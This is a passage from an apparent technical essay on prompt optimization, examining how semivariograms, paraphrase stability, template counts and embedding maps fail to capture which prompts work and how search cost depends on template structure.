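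Zhu and colleagues point out that correlations of this kind can mislead when prompts form clusters with different average scores. They consider the semivariogram more robust, but clusters can distort it too. If one cluster averages 0.70 and another 0.60, a typical pair with one prompt from each contributes 0.005 at the distance that separates the clusters. Their fitted curve can also only rise with distance, so it would smooth out a pattern like the one in Hintze's second set.

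Maps of accuracy also don't show how much individual answers change when a prompt is reworded. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) paraphrased each prompt for Llama 3 70B three times and counted how many answers changed. Prompts with similar accuracy differed widely in how many of their answers changed.

### What the number of templates leaves out

Zhang and colleagues estimate the size of the prompt space to study how to find the best prompt. Their count of templates, C(n,s), doesn't include accuracy or distance, so it can't show whether the space is smooth or how many of the templates work.

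In a random search, the share of templates that work matters more than the total number. If one template in a hundred is good enough, finding one takes about a hundred attempts on average, whether there are a thousand templates or 10^67.

When a search learns from its results, its speed also depends on how the good templates are arranged. The earlier example, a 20-bit state with three bits written per step, has 1,140 templates. Each has 51 neighbours, made by swapping one of its three bits for one of the other 17. Suppose one template is best. If accuracy rises with every correct bit, a search that tests all the neighbours and moves to the most accurate one will find the best template in at most three rounds, or 153 tests. If accuracy improves only when all three bits are correct, a wrong template's accuracy doesn't show how close it is to the best one, and the search takes about 570 tests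 on average.

The embedding maps don't show which case is closer to the truth for reasoning tasks, because they measure similarity between texts, not between the information that templates tell the model to write down. On the parity task, an instruction to write a running count after each letter could be worded almost identically to an instruction to write yes or no after each letter, yet GPT-4o mini did far better with the running count. Two differently worded requests for a running count could also be far apart on an embedding map and still specify the same template.
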